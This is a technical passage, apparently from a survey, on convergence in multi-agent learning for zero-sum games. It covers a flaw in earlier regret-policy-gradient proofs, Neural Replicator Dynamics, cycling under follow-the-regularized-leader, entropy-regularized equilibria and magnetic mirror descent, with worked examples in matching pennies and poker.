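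An action at one information state might have regret +3 in odd rounds, when the player's own policy reaches the state with probability 0.1, and regret −1 in even rounds, when that probability is 0.3.

| Round | Regret | Weight | Weighted total | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | +3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.3 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | −1 | 0.3 | 0 | 100 |

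The weighted total returns to zero every second round, but the unweighted total grows by 1 per round on average. Dividing zero by the smallest weight, 0.1, wrongly suggests that there is no regret.

The proof of Theorem 2 has the same gap, with weights of $1/B_{-i}^t(s)$. Suppose an action's advantage alternates between +1 and −1, and the opponent plays towards the state with probability 0.5 when the advantage is +1 and 0.1 when it is −1. The advantages sum to zero over every two rounds, but CFR's regrets are +0.5 and −0.1, so their total grows by 0.4.

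In the appendix on corrections, Srinivasan and colleagues say that both bounds need an additional term of order $T$. With that term, the bounds allow total regret to grow in proportion to $T$, so average regret need not shrink. Even a player that never learns satisfies such a bound if its payoffs are bounded.

They tried to repair the proofs with stronger properties of the gradient method. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) describes learning algorithms, including online gradient descent with linear costs, whose regret is bounded in absolute value, so they also cannot do much better than the best fixed choice. This property does not rule out the sequence in the table, whose weighted total stays between 0 and 0.3. The team also tried to use the shrinking step size, which prevents the policy from jumping back and forth between rounds late in a run. That argument fails because of slower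 swings, such as a triangular wave of decreasing amplitude, in which the positive regrets still add up faster than $\sqrt{T}$. They do not know how often such sequences occur in practice. The counterexample is a sequence of numbers and not a game, so it invalidates the proof without showing that the algorithm fails.

Part of Theorem 1 still holds. A player's earlier choices can't affect the chance of reaching that player's first decision, because there are none, so the weight $\rho_i^t(s)$ there is always 1 and the weighted and unweighted totals are the same. The original argument therefore holds in matrix games, and for any player who never acts twice, such as the second player in Kuhn poker. It fails for most of Leduc, where 918 of the 936 information states come after an earlier decision by the same player.

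Many readers accepted the original theorems. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer summarized the result as an actor-critic that minimizes regret and converges to a Nash equilibrium, though only under a very specific setup. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that these methods are forms of CFR and that convergence to equilibrium "is guaranteed". The abstract on the conference website still includes the phrase "previously unknown convergence guarantees". Perolat and colleagues describe the paper in two incompatible ways. In discussing their experiments, they say that it proves convergence only for the average policy. In their review of related work, they say that it shows convergence of the average empirically, without formal proof, which matches the corrected paper.

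Even the original theorems did not cover the learners in the paper's Leduc experiment, which used neural networks, sampled hands and an entropy cost.

### The current and average policy in matrix games

Srinivasan and colleagues also plotted how RPG behaves with infinitely small learning steps in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and two variants of rock-paper-scissors with different payoffs. They compared it with the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which each action's probability grows in proportion to its advantage: $\dot\pi(a) = \pi(a)\,A(a)$. Under both rules, the current policy circled the equilibrium in every game, and its average over time converged to the equilibrium.

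The average policy does not converge in every such game. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, studied a biased rock-paper-scissors in which rock beating scissors is worth 3 and every other win is worth 1. In equilibrium, both players choose paper 60% of the time. The average policy converged under the replicator dynamics but not under softmax policy gradient, which is another name for QPG. The two papers' results do not contradict each other, because the papers used different payoffs and RPG multiplies QPG's step by the number of actions with positive advantages.

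The cause of this failure is similar to the error in the 2018 proofs. Suppose the players' policies return to their starting point after each cycle. Under the replicator dynamics, $\log \pi(a)$ changes at the rate $A(a)$. Each action's advantages must therefore sum to zero over the cycle, so no fixed action would have done better in hindsight and the average policies form an equilibrium. Softmax policy gradient changes each logit at the rate $\pi(a)\,A(a)$, so only the sum of its advantages weighted by $\pi(a)$ must be zero. An action can still have a large unweighted regret if its advantage is highest when the policy rarely plays it.

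### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues proposed an update without this weighting. The factor $\pi(a)$ comes from differentiating the softmax. In a game with one decision and a step size of $\alpha$, softmax policy gradient changes the logits by

$$y^{t+1}(a) = y^t(a) + \alpha\,\pi^t(a)\,A^t(a).$$

Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) leaves out the factor:

$$y^{t+1}(a) = y^t(a) + \alpha\,A^t(a).$$

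If the policy plays an action 1% of the time, NeuRD changes that action's logit 100 times as much as softmax policy gradient does. In a neural network, this takes a one-line code change that replaces the gradient of the probabilities with the gradient of the logits.

A simple test in matching pennies shows the effect of the factor. The learner tries to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, the learner is playing heads nearly all the time. Tails now has a large advantage but a tiny probability, so policy gradient raises its logit slowly. Heads has a large probability, but its advantage is close to zero because it makes up almost the whole mixture, so its logit also falls slowly. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. When Hennes and colleagues added a third action that always loses,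 the regret grew in proportion to $T$. Hedge, a standard regret minimizer, kept its regret nearly constant in both versions.

Hedge gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its accumulated payoffs, $\pi^{T+1}(a) \propto \exp\left(\alpha \sum_{t \le T} u^t(a)\right)$. In the tabular case with a single decision, NeuRD is the same algorithm. Its logits accumulate advantages instead of payoffs, but in any given round the two differ by the same amount for every action, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax.

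In a sequential game, the tabular version of NeuRD multiplies each advantage by $B_{-i}(s)$, which turns it back into CFR's regret:

$$y^{t+1}(s,a) = y^t(s,a) + \alpha(s)\,B_{-i}^t(s)\,A^t(s,a) = y^t(s,a) + \alpha(s)\,r^t(s,a).$$

This is CFR with Hedge in place of regret matching. The step size is constant during a run, so every iteration's regret has the same weight and the problem with the 2018 proofs does not arise. If the players choose the step size to suit the planned number of iterations, each one's total regret is at most

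$$|\mathcal{S}_i|\,\Delta\sqrt{2\,T \ln |A|}.$$

The average policy therefore converges to equilibrium. For Leduc, the formula bounds NashConv by about 36,000/√T, slightly better than the 42,000/√T for regret matching. The 2019 survey attributes the equivalence with Hedge to an ordinary actor-critic with a tabular softmax policy, but the equivalence holds only when the factor $\pi(a)$ is removed.

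Hennes and colleagues compared the NeuRD and policy gradient updates in tabular Leduc poker, using CFR's weighting for both so that they differed only in the factor $\pi(a)$. They tried nine step sizes from 0.5 to 4. NeuRD's average policy approached equilibrium faster and came closer to it.

The guarantee does not carry over automatically to NeuRD with sampled games, where the learner updates only the states it visits and does not multiply by $B_{-i}(s)$. Since it visits $s$ with probability $\rho_i(s)\,B_{-i}(s)$, its expected update is proportional to $\rho_i(s)\,r(s,a)$. This puts the player's own reach probability back in the sum, as in Theorem 1. In their neural-network experiments, Hennes and colleagues also avoided the work of averaging networks by measuring the current policy, and they added an entropy term to help it converge.

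Without such a term, tabular NeuRD has no general guarantee that its current policy converges. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) lists Hedge among the algorithms whose current policy is known not to converge in general, even in matrix games.

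## Why can the current policy cycle forever?

Two players who both keep their regret low can still cycle around an equilibrium indefinitely, because each player's improvement changes the other's best response. The cleanest proofs are for continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL, or FoReL in some papers), a family of regret minimizers that includes Hedge. In continuous time, policies change smoothly instead of in steps. In matching pennies, play stays on a closed curve, which can be proved in a few lines of calculus. Perolat and colleagues extended the result to sequential games that have an interior equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action a positive probability. Kuhn and Leduc poker have no such equilibrium.

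### Follow-the-regularized-leader

An FTRL player in a matrix game keeps a score $y_i(a)$ for each action, equal to the total payoff the action would have earned so far. If the player always chose the action with the top score, the policy would jump from one extreme to another whenever the lead changed. The player therefore maximizes the expected score minus a convex penalty $h$, called the regularizer:

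$$\dot y_i(a) = u_i(a, \pi_{-i}), \qquad \pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi'} \Big[ \sum_a \pi'(a)\, y_i(a) - h(\pi') \Big].$$

The dot stands for the rate of change over time. When $h$ is negative entropy, the solution is the softmax $\pi_i(a) \propto e^{y_i(a)}$, which makes FTRL the continuous-time version of Hedge. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi_i(a) = u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b)\, u_i(b, \pi_{-i}) = A_i(a),$$

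which is the replicator dynamics from the previous section. Another common choice of $h$, half the sum of the squared probabilities, leads to a form of gradient ascent that can drop an action entirely and pick it up again later.

In FTRL, the entropy in the regularizer $h$ has less influence as the run goes on. If the scores start at zero, then at time $t$ they equal $t$ times the average payoffs, so the player maximizes average payoff plus $H(\pi)/t$. The weight on entropy is 0.1 at $t = 10$ and 0.001 at $t = 1000$, so against an opponent who never changes, the player ends up choosing the best action almost every time. An entropy term in the game's payoff $u_i$ is added to the scores at every moment along with the rest of the payoff, so it keeps its weight $\eta$ however long the run lasts. That permanent term damps the cycles, whereas the regularizer in FTRL does not.

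*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that in continuous time, an FTRL player's average regret at time $t$ is at most $(\max h - \min h)/t$, whatever the opponent does. With entropy and two actions, this bound is $0.693/t$, so the NashConv of the average policy is at most $1.39/t$. The paper also proves that in a zero-sum matrix game with an interior equilibrium, almost every run keeps returning close to its starting point, even if the two players use different regularizers.

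### The closed curve in matching pennies

Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the pennies match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of heads for players 1 and 2. In equilibrium both are one half. The replicator dynamics, as Engel and Piliouras (2023), in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, write them out for this game, are

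$$\dot p = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \dot q = 2q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

The KL divergence from the equilibrium policy to player 1's current policy is $-\tfrac12 \log[4p(1-p)]$, and player 2's has the same form. Their sum is

$$K = -\tfrac12 \log[4p(1-p)] - \tfrac12 \log[4q(1-q)].$$

Differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\dot K = -\frac{(1-2p)\,\dot p}{2p(1-p)} - \frac{(1-2q)\,\dot q}{2q(1-q)} = -(1-2p)(2q-1) - (1-2q)(1-2p) = 0.$$

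When one player moves closer to equilibrium, the other moves away by the same amount. Since $K$ is constant, the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ is too, so play stays on a closed curve around the equilibrium.

Suppose player 1 starts by playing heads 80% of the time and player 2 starts at 50%. Player 2 profits from mismatches, so it moves towards tails. Once player 2 favors tails, player 1 moves towards tails too, and by the time player 1 reaches 50% heads, player 2 is at 20%. Player 1 continues towards tails while player 2 turns back towards heads, and the players pass through (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before returning to (0.8, 0.5). NashConv in this game is $|2p-1| + |2q-1|$, which ranges from 0.60 to 0.89 on this curve. It is 0.60 at the start, so no iterate improves on the starting policy.

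The average policy does reach equilibrium. Over one period of any closed cycle of the replicator dynamics, each action's advantage averages zero, so here $p$ and $q$ both average one half.

### Recurrence in sequential games

In a sequential game, FTRL keeps a separate set of scores at each information state and adds up the counterfactual values that CFR uses, so that $\dot y(s,a) = v_i(s,a)$. With entropy as the regularizer, this is tabular Neural Replicator Dynamics in continuous time, and $\log \pi_i(a \mid s)$ changes at the rate $r(s,a)$, CFR's regret. The quantity to follow is a weighted sum of KL divergences from an equilibrium $\pi^*$:

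$$K = \sum_i \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_i} \rho_i^*(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i^*(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The weight $\rho_i^*(s)$ is player $i$'s own reach probability under $\pi^*$. At each state the divergence changes at the rate $-\sum_a \pi_i^*(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$. Added up over a player's states with these weights, the regrets give exactly what the player would gain by switching to $\pi_i^*$. The two players' current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum, which leaves

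$$\dot K = u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) - u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2).$$

If $\pi^*$ is interior, player 1 is indifferent between all actions against $\pi_2^*$, because the equilibrium uses them all. Every policy of player 1 therefore earns the value of the game against $\pi_2^*$. The same holds for player 2 against $\pi_1^*$, so both terms equal the value and $K$ is constant. An interior equilibrium also gives every state a positive weight, so no probability can approach zero, because its logarithm would push $K$ above its fixed value. The differences between the logits at each state therefore stay bounded.

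Besides bounded orbits, the proof by Perolat and colleagues requires the dynamics to preserve volume. A region of starting points may stretch and bend as it moves through the space of logits, but its volume stays the same. In a matrix game, volume is preserved because a player's payoff for an action does not depend on that player's own policy. In a sequential game it can, since the value of raising now depends on what the player will do after a later re-raise. But $v_i(s,a)$ does not depend on the player's policy at $s$, because a player with perfect recall never returns to the same information state. Changing a logit therefore has no direct effect on its own rate of change. The divergence of the flow is the sum of these effects, so it is zero and volume is preserved.

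Poincaré proved in 1890, while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity, that if a system's orbits stay bounded and its motion preserves volume, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often. The proof follows a small ball of starting points. Its images after 1, 2, 3 and more units of time all have the same volume and lie in one bounded region, so they cannot all be disjoint. If the images after 5 and 12 units overlap, running both back by 5 units shows that the image after 7 units overlaps the original ball, so some trajectories that started in the ball have returned to it. Repeating the argument on ever smaller balls gives the full result. A trajectory that keeps returning this way cannot converge to any point other than its start.

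Recurrent play need not follow a closed curve, as it does in matching pennies. That game has only two free probabilities, so fixing $K$ leaves a single loop. In a larger game, fixing $K$ leaves a surface of many dimensions, and play can move around on it for a long time before it comes near its starting point again.

### Discrete steps and noise

Computers run algorithms in discrete steps, and with discrete steps the multiplicative weights update, also called Hedge, moves away from equilibrium instead of cycling around it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, show that in a matrix game with an interior equilibrium, the KL divergence from equilibrium never falls, and play moves towards the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero.

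As a function of the logits, $K$ is convex, like a bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium. In continuous time, the players move along a contour of the bowl. A discrete step instead follows the tangent to that contour, which leads uphill because $K$ is convex. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) also describes the update as a forward Euler discretization of the continuous flow. The table shows these updates in matching pennies with a step size of $\alpha = 0.5$, from the same starting point as before.

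| Step | Heads probability (player 1, player 2) | Same quarter-lap in continuous time | $K$ | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800, 0.500 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.467, 0.122 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.066, 0.499 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 13 | 0.558, 0.971 | 0.5, 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 18 | 0.987, 0.557 | 0.8, 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.09 |

After one lap, player 1 plays heads 98.7% of the time instead of 80%. Yet the average of the first 18 policies is (0.494, 0.581), with a NashConv of only 0.18.

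Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each step multiplies $K$ by about $1 + \alpha^2$, and a lap takes about $2\pi/\alpha$ steps. A step size of 0.1 therefore raises $K$ by about 87% per lap, and a step size of 0.01 by about 6%. Shrinking the step size as $1/\sqrt{t}$, a common choice for keeping regret low, multiplies $K$ by about $1 + 1/t$ in round $t$, and so by about $T + 1$ over $T$ rounds, as long as play stays close enough to equilibrium for the approximation to hold. Bailey and Piliouras find the same outward movement with decreasing step sizes and with other regularizers. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) tracks volume instead of KL divergence and finds that play does not stay within a reasonable range of equilibrium in almost all zero-sum matrix games, although one of its main theorems does not cover standard rock-paper-scissors.

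Noise also pushes play outwards, for a related reason. A random shock to the logits that averages zero still raises a convex function of them on average. This matters for learners that estimate payoffs from sampled games. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, add random shocks to the payoffs in continuous-time FTRL. In any matrix game and at any noise level, every player then comes arbitrarily close to a deterministic policy in finite time, and play can converge only to a deterministic equilibrium. Matching pennies has none, so the noisy dynamics cannot converge in that game. In a similar model, Engel and Piliouras find that the players spend almost all their time near deterministic policies. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) treats discrete steps and proves that once play leaves a closed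 region away from the boundary, the expected time until it returns is infinite. All these results on steps and noise concern matrix games or networks of them, not sequential games.

### Poker leaves some actions unused

Without an interior equilibrium, $K$ can fall but never rise. Each player's equilibrium policy guarantees that player at least their value of the game, so $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*)$ is at most player 1's value and $u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2)$ is at least that value. The formula for $\dot K$ then gives $\dot K \le 0$.

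Engel and Piliouras give player 1 in matching pennies a third action, which loses 2 whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium play never uses it. Under the replicator dynamics, $K$ now falls at a rate of twice the third action's probability. But that probability shrinks quickly, because its ratio to the geometric mean of the other two falls as $e^{-2t}$. If player 1 starts with probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 and player 2 starts at 50–50, $K$ starts at 0.33 and can fall by at most 0.14 in total. Play ends up circling the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies on a somewhat smaller loop, where NashConv never drops below 0.56.

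Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, in zero-sum matrix games, FTRL abandons every action that no equilibrium uses. They give only a heuristic argument that play then cycles endlessly among the remaining actions. If the game has only one equilibrium and it is deterministic, each player has a single action left and the current policy converges. Perolat and colleagues likewise note that a deterministic equilibrium can attract play in a sequential game.

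Neither Kuhn nor Leduc poker has an interior equilibrium, because a single bad action is enough to rule one out. In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the jack always loses 2 chips, while folding loses 1. If both policies gave every action a positive probability, a player would sometimes face a bet with the jack and would gain by never calling. In Leduc, a player whose private card matches the public card cannot lose at showdown, because both cards of that rank are taken. Calling after the last allowed raise therefore always wins, while folding gives up the pot, so the player would gain by never folding there.

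Kuhn poker has no deterministic equilibrium for play to converge to. In equilibrium, the second player must bet with the jack after a check one third of the time, and call a bet with the queen one third of the time. In every equilibrium, the players randomize at some information states and leave some actions unused at others.

The recurrence theorem therefore applies to neither game. The dynamics still preserve volume in Leduc, but the argument that orbits stay bounded fails because the logit for folding a hand that is certain to win can fall arbitrarily far below the logit for calling. In continuous time with entropy as the regularizer, $K$ must converge to some value, but the proof doesn't establish whether that value is zero. If it is, the current policy matches the equilibrium in the limit wherever $K$'s weights are positive.

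Cycling in Leduc is thus unproved, and the evidence for it comes from experimental runs. Perolat and colleagues plot tabular runs in both Kuhn and Leduc, but finite runs cannot establish that a policy will keep cycling. They say that their neural-network learner may diverge in Leduc when the regularization is weak. Cycling could cause that, but so could errors in the networks or noise from sampled hands.

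## How does an entropy term make the current policy converge, and to what?

Perolat and colleagues stop the cycling by adding a term to the payoffs that penalizes each player for deviating from a fixed reference policy. In continuous time, the current policy then converges exponentially fast, even in games such as Leduc poker that have no interior equilibrium. It converges to the equilibrium of the modified game, which usually differs from an equilibrium of the original. A larger weight $\eta$ on the term makes convergence faster but increases the error.

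### The changed payoff

Take a matrix game and a reference policy $\mu$ that gives every action a positive probability. When the players choose actions $a_i$ and $a_{-i}$, player $i$ now receives

$$r_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - \eta\,\big[\ell_i(a_i) - \ell_{-i}(a_{-i})\big], \qquad \text{where } \ell_i(a) = \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\mu_i(a)}.$$

The term $\ell_i(a_i)$ lowers the player's reward for an action that the current policy plays more often than the reference does, and raises it for one played less often. With two actions, a uniform reference and $\eta = 0.1$, the reward falls by 0.059 for an action with probability 0.9 and rises by 0.161 for an action with probability 0.1. On average, the term reduces the player's reward by $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \mu_i)$, which for a uniform reference is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus minus a constant. The term $\ell_{-i}(a_{-i})$ changes each player's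 reward by the opposite of the opponent's adjustment, so the game stays zero-sum. In a matrix game, it adds the same amount to all of a player's actions and does not affect the choice between them.

The effect on follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) is that old payoffs fade. With entropy as the regularizer, $\log \pi_i(a)$ equals the score $y_i(a)$ minus a number common to all actions, so the scores now obey

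$$\dot y_i(a) = u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) - \eta\, y_i(a) + \eta \log \mu_i(a) + \text{(the same for every action)}.$$

A payoff earned $\tau$ units of time ago counts with weight $e^{-\eta\tau}$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the weight falls to about one tenth after 23 units. Plain FTRL doesn't discount past payoffs, so an action's lead from half a cycle earlier still counts in full and carries the player past the equilibrium.

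### From a constant distance to a shrinking one

Write $\pi^\eta$ for the equilibrium of the changed game, and let $K = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^\eta, \pi_i)$. This is the distance that stayed constant in matching pennies, measured from the new equilibrium. Each $\log \pi_i(a)$ still grows at the rate of the action's advantage, now computed from the changed payoffs, so

$$\dot K = \sum_i \sum_a \big(\pi_i(a) - \pi_i^\eta(a)\big)\left[ u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) - \eta \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\mu_i(a)} \right].$$

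Because the original game is zero-sum, its payoffs contribute $\sum_i u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^\eta)$ to this sum. That quantity was zero when $K$ measured the distance from an interior equilibrium of the original game. Here it is not. At $\pi^\eta$, no player can gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, which requires

$$u_i(a, \pi_{-i}^\eta) = \eta \log \frac{\pi_i^\eta(a)}{\mu_i(a)} + c_i$$

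for every action, with a constant $c_i$. Multiplying by $\pi_i(a) - \pi_i^\eta(a)$ and adding up removes the constant, because the differences sum to zero. Substituting the result into $\dot K$ cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$\dot K = -\eta \sum_i \Big[ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^\eta, \pi_i) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \pi_i^\eta) \Big] \le -\eta K.$$

Hence $K(t) \le K(0)\,e^{-\eta t}$. $K$ is therefore a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until it reaches its minimum. Perolat and colleagues obtain the same inequality by keeping the first divergence and dropping the rest, which cannot be positive because $\pi^\eta$ is an equilibrium of the changed game. Near the equilibrium the two divergences are almost equal, so $K$ falls at a rate of about $2\eta$.

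In matching pennies with a uniform reference, $\pi^\eta$ is the ordinary 50–50 equilibrium. From the earlier starting point of 80% and 50% heads, $K$ begins at 0.22. With $\eta = 0.1$, $K$ is at most 0.0015 after 50 units of time, so NashConv is below 0.08. Without the entropy term, NashConv never drops below 0.60 from the same starting point.

### Two theorems for sequential games

In a sequential game, $K$ is again the sum of the divergences at all information states, each weighted by the player's own reach probability under the equilibrium. The changed game always has an interior equilibrium, even when the original game has none, because the reward for playing an action slightly more often grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. Perolat and colleagues also show that this equilibrium is unique.

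Their Theorem 5.1 divides the penalty at each information state by $B_{-i}(s)$, the probability that chance and the opponent play towards $s$. Player $i$ pays

$$\frac{\eta}{B_{-i}(s)} \log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\mu_i(a \mid s)}$$

for choosing $a$ at $s$, and the opponent receives nothing in return. FTRL works with counterfactual values, which multiply everything that happens at $s$ by $B_{-i}(s)$. The division cancels this factor, so the damping acts at full strength everywhere and $K(t) \le K(0)\,e^{-\eta t}$, as in a matrix game. The result extends to some games with more players, such as those in which every pair of players has a zero-sum game of its own.

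The division has practical drawbacks. If chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to a state only once in a thousand games, the division makes the penalty there a thousand times larger. Computing the penalty also requires the opponent's policy, so the players cannot learn independently. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the method's disadvantages.

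Theorem 5.2 leaves out the division and pays the opponent the opposite amount, as in the matrix game. This suits learning from sampled hands better, but the damping at $s$ now carries the factor $B_{-i}(s)$, and the guarantee weakens to

$$K(t) \le K(0)\,e^{-\eta \zeta t},$$

where $\zeta$ is the smallest value of $B_{-i}(s)$ over all information states and all policies at least as close to the equilibrium as the starting one.

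In Leduc, a run that starts from uniform policies has $\zeta \le 1/1080$. The deal produces a given private card and public card with probability 1/30, and if the first player chooses uniformly among the legal actions, some of the second player's states have $B_{-i}(s) = 1/1080$. With $\eta = 0.1$, Theorem 5.1 guarantees that $K$ falls to a tenth of its initial value within 23 units of time, whereas Theorem 5.2 can guarantee this only after about 25,000 or more. The bound in Theorem 5.2 is a worst case over all states, and states that come up often settle much sooner.

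Both theorems assume a tabular policy, exact values and continuous time. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022) write in *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* that work of this kind gives a convergence rate only to the regularized equilibrium, not to the equilibrium of the original game.

### What the regularized equilibrium looks like

Solving the condition on $u_i(a, \pi_{-i}^\eta)$ for the policy gives

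$$\pi_i^\eta(a) \propto \mu_i(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{u_i(a, \pi_{-i}^\eta)}{\eta}\right).$$

With a uniform reference policy, this is the logit quantal response equilibrium, which the economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player chooses better actions more often but never chooses the best one every time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as the fixed point of self-play in which every player uses a softmax policy at a temperature that never falls, and adds that many multi-agent programs run this loop.

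Its distance from an exact equilibrium has a simple bound. With a uniform reference, each player's policy maximizes payoff plus $\eta$ times entropy. Switching to a deterministic best response gives up all the entropy, and the switch cannot improve the combined total. So the gain in payoff is at most $\eta H(\pi_i^\eta)$. Entropy over $m$ actions never exceeds $\log m$, and therefore, if the players have $m$ and $n$ actions,

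$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi^\eta) \le \eta\,(\log m + \log n).$$

For a matrix game the gain also has an exact formula, because the payoffs at the regularized equilibrium equal $\eta \log \pi_i^\eta(a)$ plus a constant:

$$\delta_i(\pi^\eta) = \eta \left[ H(\pi_i^\eta) + \log \max_a \pi_i^\eta(a) \right].$$

The bracket is zero for a uniform policy, so matching pennies has no error at any $\eta$. With two actions the bracket never exceeds 0.279, so the NashConv of the regularized equilibrium in a two-by-two game is at most about $0.56\,\eta$, compared with $1.39\,\eta$ from the general bound.

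The same argument applies to a sequential game with the undivided penalty of Theorem 5.2. We replace $\log m$ with the largest sum a player can reach in one play by adding the logarithm of the number of legal actions at each of their decisions. In Leduc, this maximum is $\log 6$ per betting round for the first player and $\log 4$ for the second. There are two rounds, so NashConv is at most $2(\log 6 + \log 4)\,\eta$, or about $6.4\,\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the bound is 0.64, though the actual error may be smaller.

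### A worked example

The matrix game from the discussion of CFR,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

also appears in Perolat and colleagues, who plot how learning settles down in it for several values of $\eta$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their first actions. The row player's first action is better than the second by $13q - 11$, and the column player's first action is better by $11 - 13p$. With a uniform reference, the regularized equilibrium solves

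$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{13q - 11}{\eta}, \qquad \log \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{11 - 13p}{\eta}.$$

| $\eta$ | $p$ (row) | $q$ (column) | NashConv | Bound, $1.39\,\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.431 | 0.632 | 3.19 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.455 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.052 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 0 (exact equilibrium) | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0 | 0 |

For small $\eta$, NashConv is about $0.52\,\eta$, so a tenth of the weight means a tenth of the error.

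The entropy term can move a player away from uniform play, so it does not simply blend the equilibrium with uniform play. At $\eta = 1$, the row player's probability of choosing its first action falls from 0.846 to 0.675, closer to 50–50, but the column player's rises from 0.846 to 0.902. The column player loses 10 when both choose their second actions, and the row player now chooses its second action more often. Avoiding that loss is worth more to the column player than the extra entropy.

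### The choice of reference policy

A good reference policy can make the error small even when $\eta$ is large. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) prove that the regularized equilibrium has a total divergence of at most $\epsilon/\eta$ from the reference, where $\epsilon$ measures how exploitable the reference is. Either player could play the reference and incur no penalty, so at equilibrium the penalties cannot exceed what an opponent could win against the reference. If the reference is an equilibrium, $\epsilon = 0$ and the regularized equilibrium coincides with it.

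In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) found that NashConv depended heavily on the choice of fixed reference policy. The experiments used Kuhn poker and four small matrix games, mostly with $\eta = 0.5$. When the reference was an exact equilibrium, the median NashConv was about 10<sup>−8</sup>. When it was a mixture of an equilibrium and uniform play, NashConv was 0.08 to 0.25.

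The reference also determines which equilibrium a learner approaches when the game has several. In Kuhn poker's equilibria, the first player opens by betting with the jack between zero and a third of the time. Leal conjectures that as $\eta$ shrinks, the regularized equilibrium approaches the exact equilibrium with the smallest reach-weighted KL divergence from the reference. For a uniform reference, the first player bets with the jack 20.1% of the time in this equilibrium. Across 75 reference policies, the equilibrium the learner reached closely followed the prediction, with a slope of 0.97 (a perfect match would give 1).

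### Magnetic mirror descent

The proofs in continuous time leave out the outward drift that discrete steps cause. Sokota and colleagues handle it with magnetic mirror descent (MMD), in which the reference policy is the "magnet". With step size $\alpha$, each player in a matrix game moves to

$$\pi^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \left\{ \sum_a \pi(a)\, q^t(a) - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^t) \right\},$$

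where $q^t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. (The paper uses the two Greek letters the other way round.) The solution is

$$\pi^{t+1}(a) \propto \left[ \pi^t(a)\, \mu(a)^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\alpha q^t(a)} \right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

With $\eta = 0$, MMD is Hedge. $\eta$ determines the fixed points of the update, while $\alpha$ affects only the path, because the last penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing. Suppose a player chooses heads 80% of the time while both actions are equally good. Hedge doesn't change the policy, but MMD with $\alpha = \eta = 0.5$ and a uniform reference lowers the probability of heads to 75.2% in one update.

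The convergence theorem for matrix games requires both players to update simultaneously from exact payoffs, with $\eta > 0$ and a step size of at most $\eta/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. Then

$$K^{t+1} \le \frac{K^t}{1 + \alpha\eta}.$$

This is linear convergence, meaning that every step reduces the error by at least a constant factor. The proof has the same structure as the continuous-time one. The magnet's pull lowers $K$ by at least $\alpha\eta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the new policy and the regularized equilibrium. The discrete step raises $K$ by at most $\alpha^2 L^2$ times one of them, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{t+1}, \pi^\eta)$. The continuous-time proof could discard this divergence, but here it offsets the increase, and the condition on the step size ensures that the pull is strong enough.

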